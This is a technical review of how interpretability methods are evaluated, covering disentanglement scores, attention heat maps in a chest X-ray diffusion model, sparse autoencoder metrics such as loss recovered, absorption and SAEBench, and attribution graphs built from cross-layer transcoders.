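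Locatello and colleagues found a pair of trained models that the two scores ranked in opposite orders, although they looked about equally disentangled.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The researchers had looked for an extreme case. MIG and DCI were among the scores that agreed best overall, so replacing one with the other might not change a comparison of many models much. But when comparing two particular models, the choice of score can determine which one ranks higher.

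All this work used artificial or carefully staged pictures, where researchers knew every factor. For photographs of faces, Kim and Mnih could only change one number at a time and see how the picture changed.

### Chest X-rays

Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability*, fine-tuned (trained further) Stable Diffusion 2, a diffusion model that makes pictures from text, on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. In one version they also trained the text encoder, which is the usual practice because it gives better pictures. In the other they froze the text encoder (left it unchanged).

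They scored interpretability using the model's attention, which links each word of the prompt to places in the picture. For a report that mentions pneumonia, they averaged the attention for that word over many steps to make a heat map, and compared the map with the area radiologists had marked on a real X-ray. The main score, AUC, is the chance that a random point inside the marked area is brighter on the map than a random point outside it, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

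They measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, using features from another network; lower scores are better. They also ran an existing disease classifier on the generated X-rays to test whether it could distinguish those showing each disease from the healthy ones.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Text encoder trained | Text encoder frozen |
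|---|---|---|---|
| Match with marked area (AUC, %) | 60.6 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightest point inside marked area (%) | 5.7 | 10 | 45 |
| FID (lower is better) | 237.6 | 61.9 | 75.5 |
| FID using a network for chest X-rays | 104.9 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| Disease classifier (AUC, %) | – | 77.3 | 77.1 |

Training the text encoder improved FID, but the heat maps were barely better than guessing and often highlighted the ribs or spine. Dombrowski and colleagues suspect that learning the medical language and the images at the same time was too hard, and that the model relied on misleading cues instead.

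The trade-off depends on the measure of quality, though. The disease classifier did almost equally well on both sets of pictures, and on six of the eight diseases it did better on those made with the frozen encoder. Freezing the encoder therefore sacrificed very little if the aim is an X-ray that shows the requested disease.

The conflict also disappeared when they fine-tuned the same model on everyday photographs, which are closer to its earlier training data. After 150,000 steps, the frozen version was better on both measures, with an FID of 19.4 against 25.0 and an AUC of 91.5 against 90.1 per cent. The conflict on X-rays may therefore come more from unfamiliar words and pictures than from interpretability itself. With only two versions, and different training lengths for the X-rays, the experiment can't trace a trade-off frontier.

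Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the usual method makes the model lose its interpretability completely, but another of their results suggests this is too strong. They measured how much more the heat map stood out inside the marked area than outside. For the disease words, this contrast was 0.13 with the trained encoder and 0.92 with the frozen one. For the marker that ends the prompt, it was 0.68 with the trained encoder and 0.72 with the frozen one. The trained encoder apparently kept much of the location information but attached it to that marker. They point out that this is less useful because one marker can't separate two findings in different parts of the chest.

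They also claim that more varied text makes the model more interpretable, but the contrast did not consistently rise with variety. With the frozen encoder, it was 0.95 for real reports, 0.42 for reports written by ChatGPT and 0.80 for bare disease names, the least varied text. With the trained encoder, it was highest for the bare names. Real reports also differ from ChatGPT's in more than variety.

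None of these measures assesses an explanation's fidelity. FID compares generated images with real ones, and the AUC compares a heat map with radiologists' judgement. If the model draws pneumonia by copying patterns around the ribs, a heat map that points to the ribs is faithful but would get a low AUC. A fidelity test would have to change the attention to "pneumonia" in one part of the image and check whether the X-ray changed there.

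### Generators with named concepts

Another approach builds the concepts into the generator. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) insert a layer that must represent concepts chosen by people, such as whether a face is smiling. The rest of the generator makes the picture from this layer. Training adds one penalty for representing the chosen concepts incorrectly and another for overlap between them and whatever else the layer represents. They applied the method to VAEs, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (where the generator is trained to make pictures that a second network classifies as real).

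This avoids the problem of *u* and *v* because people supply the concepts instead of relying on the network to discover them. But it requires labelled examples and training a generator from scratch. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) argues that this training is expensive, and instead adds the layer to a pretrained generator.

One way to test a bottleneck is to change a concept and see how the picture changes. This is closer to a fidelity test than anything in the X-ray study, since it checks whether the generator uses the concept. If switching off "smiling" reliably removes the smile, then that concept affects the picture. It may still be only part of the explanation, because the layer also needs room for details that nobody has named, and some of those may encode the smile too. FID can't show whether a generator uses its named concepts, because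 it could ignore them entirely and still make excellent pictures.

Bernold, Vandenhirtz and Bizeul (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, change the layers throughout a diffusion model so that one can trace how much each word of the prompt contributed to a picture. They report high-quality pictures and use the contributions to find failures. For example, if the prompt asks for a dog and a ball but "ball" contributed almost nothing, the ball may be missing, which someone can check by looking at the picture.

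Both approaches alter the generator, so they can make its pictures worse, whereas a post-hoc explanation leaves the generator unchanged. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) uses post-hoc explanation on FLUX, a large diffusion model. It trains sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few reusable directions, and has a language model describe what each direction seems to represent. It then strengthens some of these directions to see whether the picture changes to match the description.

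## What do sparse autoencoders show about the trade-off in language models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the work on FLUX applied to an image generator, are much more common in research on language models. Papers that introduce new SAE designs usually plot simplicity against fidelity, and several researchers have checked whether designs that do better on this plot also give better explanations.

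### From activations to latents

At each token, a language model's activation at a given layer is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. Many researchers suspect that the model stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across the whole list, and adds up the directions of the concepts that apply. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

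An SAE tries to find these directions without any labels. It has an encoder and a decoder:

*h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

The encoder multiplies the activation *x* by a grid of weights *E*, adds *b* and changes any negative result to zero (the ReLU step). The result, *h*, has one entry for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of *D*, by that latent's strength in *h*. It adds these up, along with *c*, to get *x̂*, a copy of the activation. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has numbers, but training pushes most of the strengths to zero. It minimises

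‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

which is the squared error of the copy plus λ times the sum of the strengths.

For example, an activation of two numbers, (3, 1), can be reconstructed from two latents that each point along one axis. Using both, at strengths 3 and 1, copies the activation exactly, so the loss is just the sparsity penalty, 4λ. Using only the first, at strength 3, leaves a squared error of 1, so the loss is 1 + 3λ. Using both gives the lower loss when λ is 0.5 (2 against 2.5), but using only the first does when λ is 2 (7 against 8).

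The penalty also weakens the latents it keeps, because lowering their strength reduces the penalty. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid this by replacing the penalty with a TopK design, which keeps the *k* strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

An SAE describes the state of one layer, but not how the model computed that state. Related networks, such as cross-layer transcoders, are designed to show that computation.

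### Drawing the curve

For SAEs, L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Researchers train several SAEs on the same language model with different values of λ or *k*, and plot the fidelity of each against its L0. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this as a standard evaluation, with an L0 of 80 or 160 at each dictionary size (the number of latents in the SAE).

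Every point on the curve is a separately trained SAE for the same language model. Going from 80 latents to 160 therefore adds latents and can also change what all of them respond to.

L0 is also a rough proxy for a reader's effort. At an L0 of 80, someone reading a 100-token prompt would have 8,000 active latents to interpret at a single layer. And L0 ignores dictionary size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible position on the curve, but reveal nothing about how the model organises its concepts.

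### What 98 per cent recovered can hide

One way to score fidelity is to put the SAE's copy back into the language model in place of the real activation and see how much worse the model predicts text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formula:

loss recovered = 1 − (*L*(SAE) − *L*(original)) / (*L*(zero) − *L*(original))

*L* is the model's average prediction loss, and *L*(zero) is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect copy scores 100 per cent and a copy of all zeros scores 0.

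Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 with the SAE's copy and 12 with zeros. Then the loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/9, or about 98 per cent.

The score is high mainly because the SAE is compared with a loss of 12, which is worse than the 10.8 a model would get by guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. Compared with a crude model whose loss was 5, the same SAE would score 90 per cent. The rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 18 per cent.

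Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2 per cent. But when GPT-4 ran on the SAE's copy of its activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. They recommend reporting this compute equivalent instead of the score, which seems much more informative about what the explanation leaves out.

Loss recovered is also an average over text. If an SAE added 5 to the loss at one token in a thousand, the average loss would rise by 0.005 and the score in the example would fall by less than 0.1 points. Those tokens could be the ones that someone investigating a rare behaviour cares about.

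### Scoring the labels

A list of active latents is useful only if people know what the latents represent, but there are too many to label by hand. Instead, a language model takes passages that activate a latent and writes a short label, such as "measurements and quantities". A model then uses the label to predict which new passages will activate the latent. The automated interpretability score is usually the share of correct predictions.

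In this report's terms, this measures the fidelity of a label to a latent, and it resembles a simulatability test with a language model as the observer. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, compared its model judge with people and found that the two agreed 97.3 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. That supports using a model as the judge, but it doesn't show that the labels help anyone understand the language model.

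Labels that are too broad can score well. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" would fit every passage that activates the unit, and it would wrongly match few random passages because few contain the word. The label would be wrong for "bus stop", but the test might never include that phrase.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different flaw in "fuzzing", a version of the test in which a language model judges whether marked words in each passage fit the label. In one public collection, the passages that didn't activate the latent had more marks. A rule that counted marks, and was given the number in those passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969 without using the labels, while language models that read the labels reached 0.838. The version described above doesn't mark words, so it doesn't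 have this flaw. In another test without such clues, Chen found that real labels predicted activations moderately well (a correlation of 0.331) and shuffled ones hardly at all (0.013). The labels therefore do contain information, but a high score on a flawed test is weak evidence of how much.

Scores also vary with the choice of test passages, text source and label-writing model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that such choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, on all four scoring methods tested. The ten or twenty best latents in one random draw of passages often overlapped with the best in another no more than chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier. An SAE's average may therefore be repeatable under one fixed procedure, but comparing averages from different papers, or picking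 a single latent because it scored well, can still be risky.

More basically, good labels may not show that an SAE has found anything the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. Compared with ordinary SAEs, these scored 0.87 rather than 0.90 on automated interpretability and did about as well at editing facts in the model.

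Calling the directions "random" is a little misleading, because training could still move them. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a genuine feature of the model, while a random direction in an activation of this size (2,304 numbers) would have about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. The score can be used to detect a badly damaged SAE, but it barely separates an ordinary SAE from one that training could adjust only slightly.

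### Why "starts with S" misses "short"

Sparsity can itself produce latents with misleading labels. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most tokens that start with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word.

A different latent, which fired on "short" and its variants, represented the first letter instead, a pattern the researchers call feature absorption. Its direction contained a small component for "starts with S", about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. When the researchers removed that component, deleting the latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

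It happens because "short" always starts with S. An SAE with one latent for "short" and another for starting with S has to use both whenever the word appears. If the "short" latent also carries the information about S, the SAE can reconstruct the activation just as accurately with one latent.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model in which one feature is active on 25 per cent of inputs and a second on 5 per cent, always together with the first. If each feature had its own latent, an average of 0.30 latents would be active per input. With absorption, the average falls to 0.25. The SAE with absorption would rank higher on the curve because it has a lower L0 and the same fidelity, even though its first latent now means "the first feature, except when the second is present".

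They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't remove it. This matters most to people who want to use a latent as an alarm. A latent labelled "deception" could work on nearly every test passage but fail to activate on one kind of deception that another latent had absorbed.

### SAEBench and the Matryoshka SAEs

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual curve predicts other qualities researchers want. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. The last column shows where one design, the Matryoshka SAE, did best on Gemma-2-2B within the typical L0 range.

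| Metric | What it tests | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a label predicts when a latent fires | No |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a known concept | Yes |
| Feature absorption | Whether latents miss cases they should cover | Yes |
| RAVEL | Whether one can edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its language | Yes |
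| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting latents for gender stops a classifier of professions from relying on it | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting latents for one category leaves others alone | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject only | No |

A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested SAEs, like Russian dolls. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. This discourages absorption. If a "starts with S" latent is in the first group, it still has to fire on "short" even when a later group has a more specialised latent for that word, because the first group must reconstruct the activation without the later latents.

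Matryoshka SAEs were the best of the seven designs at separating concepts, but their nesting reduces fidelity somewhat. At an L0 below 100, they came fifth on loss recovered, so someone choosing by the usual curve of loss recovered against L0 would have rejected them.

Larger dictionaries had a similarly mixed effect. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved both loss recovered and automated interpretability, so the trade-off seemed to ease. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The best L0 also depended on the task. Fewer active latents often helped with labelling, while more improved fidelity and reduced absorption.

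Karvonen and colleagues call the usual curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs. Their evidence supports "not sufficient" better than "necessary", since Matryoshka SAEs did well on other measures despite a middling position on the curve. The results are also less consistent on smaller models. On Pythia-160M, the advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared, possibly because such a small model represents the relevant concepts poorly.

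### When the correct dictionary loses

No one has a list of the true features of a language model, so SAEBench couldn't show how a perfect SAE would score. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They could then write down the correct SAE by hand and compare it with a trained one.

With both SAEs limited to 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88. The trained SAE's latents were mixtures of several features, but it would still rank well above the correct SAE on the curve.

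A smaller example shows how a latent that mixes features can have lower error. Suppose there are two features, A and B, at right angles and each of strength 1. Half the time both are active, and otherwise only one is. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time, the correct dictionary reconstructs single features perfectly but leaves out A or B whenever both are active, for an average squared error of 0.5. A latent halfway between A and B reconstructs the pairs perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 on each single feature, for an average of 0.25. This halves the error, but a reader can't tell from the latent which feature was present.

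Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is below the true number of active features, training moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. A latent can also mix in the negative of another feature. For example, a latent for French poetry may include a meaningless "not Harry Potter" component because discussions of French poetry rarely mention Harry Potter.

The trained SAE found the correct features when its L0 matched the true value of 11, and it mixed features again when L0 was too high. Choosing L0 is therefore partly a matter of finding the correct value, and treating every point on a trade-off curve as an acceptable compromise hides this. For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which the latents' directions overlap least. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse probing also worked best at this L0, and they conclude that most commonly used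 SAEs have too low an L0.

That conclusion depends on real models being built from separate directions, as the artificial ones are. But one counterexample is enough to show that lower error at the same L0 doesn't guarantee a more accurate account of the features.

Korznikov and colleagues found a large gap between fidelity and feature recovery in another artificial test, with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, SAEs of four designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

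### Do better labels mean better control?

SAEs can be used to steer a language model by adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the text towards a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better labels steer better in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A judge model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a very low rating on any of them lowers it sharply.

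Automated interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.298. This statistic is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and there was no clear correlation at the highest values of L0.

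Most latents steer poorly, so Wang and colleagues selected those that changed the model's next-word probabilities most. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. The τ between each SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from the selection was −0.069. They concluded that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the latents that steer best.

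The result is weaker than that. If selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, both gain 100 per cent, but the second still steers twice as well. So interpretability could be unrelated to the gain and still predict the final score. The interpretability score also describes a sample of each SAE's latents rather than the selected ones. The study does show that interpretability poorly predicts how much selection will help, and the original correlation of 0.298 is too weak to justify choosing an SAE by its labels alone.

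### Auditing the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin checked six of the evaluations in the current version of SAEBench. He first scored one SAE five times on each, changing only the random choices in the test. He used the spread in those scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

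| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The newer sae-probes works like the original sparse probing but uses 113 datasets instead of 5. For TPP, an SAE would have to score almost twice the average before a single run could show that it was better.

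Chanin next followed four SAEs through training. With 500 latents deleted, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one. With the usual 10 latents deleted, SCR still fell for two of the four.

Longer training might really make concepts harder to separate, so a falling score doesn't prove that a metric is wrong. Better evidence comes from SAEs trained on artificial activations, where Chanin could calculate how well each SAE had recovered the known features. He used a model from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) with 16,384 features, some of which are special cases of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog".

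With 10 latents deleted, TPP scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features. SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting, but a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

Sparse probing performed best, with a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the true match on tasks about features the SAEs had the capacity to learn. However, it does not distinguish well between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, although the true match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test couldn't include automated interpretability or RAVEL because they need real language.

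The audit weakens two of the five results that favoured Matryoshka SAEs, because those two used SCR and TPP. *SynthSAEBench* supports the same conclusion without either metric. In its tests, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known features best but reproduced the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, reproduced the activations well by using accidental overlaps between directions, but recovered the known features poorly.

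### What the curve is still good for

In Chanin's audit, reconstruction error, the quantity behind the usual curve, separated SAEs more clearly than any other metric. When he compared four very similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 measures could distinguish them with any confidence. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL. The curve gives repeatable results, while many alternatives produce a different winner each time, which helps explain why researchers keep using the curve.

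Loss recovered can be repeatable without showing how well an SAE has found the model's features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million, 25 million, 50 million and 500 million tokens. Training on 5 million tokens gave a loss recovered fairly close to that from 500 million. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the latents in the 5-million-token SAE had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, this rose to 29 per cent.

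More data might not raise the figure much further. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. As with the disentangled image codes, many different dictionaries can fit the same data about equally well, and we can't tell from the fit alone which one to believe.

The curve is still useful for checking claims of completeness. If someone says that 50 latents account for what a layer contributes to the model's predictions, a large rise in loss when the SAE's copy replaces the activation shows that the claim is false. The rise itself or the equivalent computing power is a better measure for this check than the percentage recovered. The curve can also show how much fidelity a particular SAE design loses as its list of latents gets shorter.

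An SAE's position on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity is a poor basis for choosing a design if the purpose is to read the latents, because absorption and mixing can both improve that position while making the labels less accurate. Someone who plans to rely on a latent should test it directly, on cases that fit its label but that another latent might have absorbed. For "starts with S", that means trying a long list of words that start with S, including common ones such as "short".

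## How much of a language model's computation does a readable circuit diagram capture?

An SAE might show that a language model represents "Texas" while answering a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not how the model got from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented a method for drawing such steps as a diagram and applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

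### A stand-in for the neurons

A transformer layer usually has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to replace the MLPs. Like an SAE, a CLT activates only a few of its latents at each token, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs instead of reconstructing its own input.

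Each latent can contribute to later layers as well as its own. For example, the CLT predicts the output of the third MLP as

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

where *a*₁ lists the strengths of the latents in layer 1, and the grid of weights *D*₁₃ converts them into a contribution to layer 3. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty for active latents.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token (its L0) and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent. The explanation of the more capable model was therefore both more complex and less accurate.

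The researchers tested the CLT as a whole by running the 18-layer model with the CLT in place of every MLP. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. To keep easy words from inflating this figure, they used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The test is also demanding because an error in one layer changes the next layer's input.

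### From the stand-in to a graph

Since the CLT alone often gives a different answer from the original model, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt they study. They record the CLT's error at every layer and token, and add it back. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values in the original model. The corrected system matches the model's output on that prompt exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

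An attribution graph shows how the corrected system produced one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the errors. An edge's value is a latent's strength multiplied by the weight connecting it to another node, so a latent of strength 2 with a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. A latent's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the errors.

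The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then removes the weaker edges between them. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the explanation. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to latents that mark the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

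### Scoring the graph

Ameisen and colleagues measured interpretability, sufficiency and what they call mechanistic faithfulness separately. For interpretability, they scored individual latents automatically and calculated the average length of the paths through a graph. The latent scores improved as the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) grew. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer.

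Sufficiency depends on how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node.

Suppose four nodes form a chain from the prompt to the output, and each gets 90 per cent of its input from the node or token before it and 10 per cent from errors. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Longer chains lower the replacement score further. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37 respectively.

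Pruning lowers completeness because the removed nodes then count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues found that they could usually remove about nine-tenths of the nodes with a 20 per cent loss of completeness. The table shows one example, in which the model had to finish the acronym of an invented organisation.

| Influence kept when choosing nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
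| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the diagram from 236 nodes to 137 lowers fidelity by 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers fidelity by 0.12, so the last step loses about ten times as much fidelity per node removed. These figures measure the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity, but only for a single prompt.

The scores describe influence within the corrected system, which may work differently from the model. To test mechanistic faithfulness, the researchers deleted latents' contributions from the model and checked whether other latents changed as the graph predicted. Across 20 prompts, the correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. They also changed activations in the same way in both the model and the corrected system. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about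 0.8), but they diverged considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test despite their lower reconstruction error.

Some successful tests of particular diagrams were easy to pass. With attention fixed, a latent's direct effect on another latent is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so only its indirect effects are informative. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

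### Adding 36 and 59

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so *Circuit Tracing* simplifies its diagrams further. The researchers choose the parts that seem most interesting and combine similar latents into boxes called supernodes.

The diagram of Haiku completing "calc: 36+59=" has several parallel paths. In one, latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that pair of digits, which activates another for "the sum ends in 5". Two other paths use the approximate sizes of the numbers, one more precisely than the other, and lead to a latent for sums near 92. Together, the paths produce 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

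The researchers tested this by reversing the activations of one box at a time. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the approximate-size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The tests therefore support the separation into paths better than they support any exact account of the arithmetic.

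Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these simplified diagrams for sufficiency, because the diagrams often leave out latents that are necessary but uninteresting, such as ones for "this is a math problem". A score would penalise that omission as much as leaving out a step that changes how a reader understands the calculation. The researchers also left readers to judge whether the boxes in the diagrams made sense.

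This is a reasonable argument against ranking diagrams by such a score, but a weaker one against reporting it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of completeness and replacement that count only the latents someone has put in a box. With such a score for the addition diagram, readers would know how much of the influence the diagram omits, and a list of the largest omissions would help them judge whether the missing influence matters.

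The labels can also be wrong. The researchers at first labelled the latent for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5", based on examples of ordinary text. They corrected this by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The same check isn't possible for a latent about refusing harmful requests, because nobody can list every possible input.

### Evaluations from 2026

Several groups have built their own versions of the method, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, reports that these groups reproduced many of the original findings. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of CLT, which differ in how they limit the number of active latents. They trained them on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and scored the unpruned graphs for 100 prompts.

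| Design | L0 (all layers) | Variation unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Even before the graph is pruned, almost 40 per cent of the influence on the output in the best design can't be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error node. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the score to its larger number of active latents, which provide more paths that avoid error nodes.

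*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training CLTs, reports higher scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. But its models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, are much smaller, so the difference may have little to do with the CLTs themselves.

The choice of fidelity measure can affect whether transcoders seem necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model's own neurons, with weak activations set to zero, did much worse than transcoders on every measure. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the strongest neurons and trained a simple linear correction for their combined output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's next-token probabilities better than per-layer transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. On the replacement score, they did worse than one family of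 transcoders but not another. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

They also found that, in later layers, over half of the activity in many transcoders came from latents that closely matched a single neuron. The other latents varied more between training runs. A diagram made of neurons consists of parts the model actually has, but the neurons were poor at representing very specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases.

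Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, scored the boxes that Ameisen and colleagues had left to readers. Sorting latents into boxes by hand can take a researcher one or two hours per graph, so they had a language model sort them using short descriptions of the latents, and compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In another test, they gave a language model a description of a box and asked which one of ten latents belonged in it. The model picked the right latent 66.6 per cent of the time for boxes made by people, 80.8 per cent for machine-made boxes of similar size and 22.1 per cent for random boxes.

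This suggests that both kinds of box are fairly coherent, but not that the machine-made ones are better. People may group latents by their role in one prompt, which a general description of the latents might not mention. In a diagram about an acronym, for example, the important fact about "digital" is that it starts with D. On arithmetic prompts, the machine's labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The test also measures only how interpretable the boxes are, not how much of the computation they cover.

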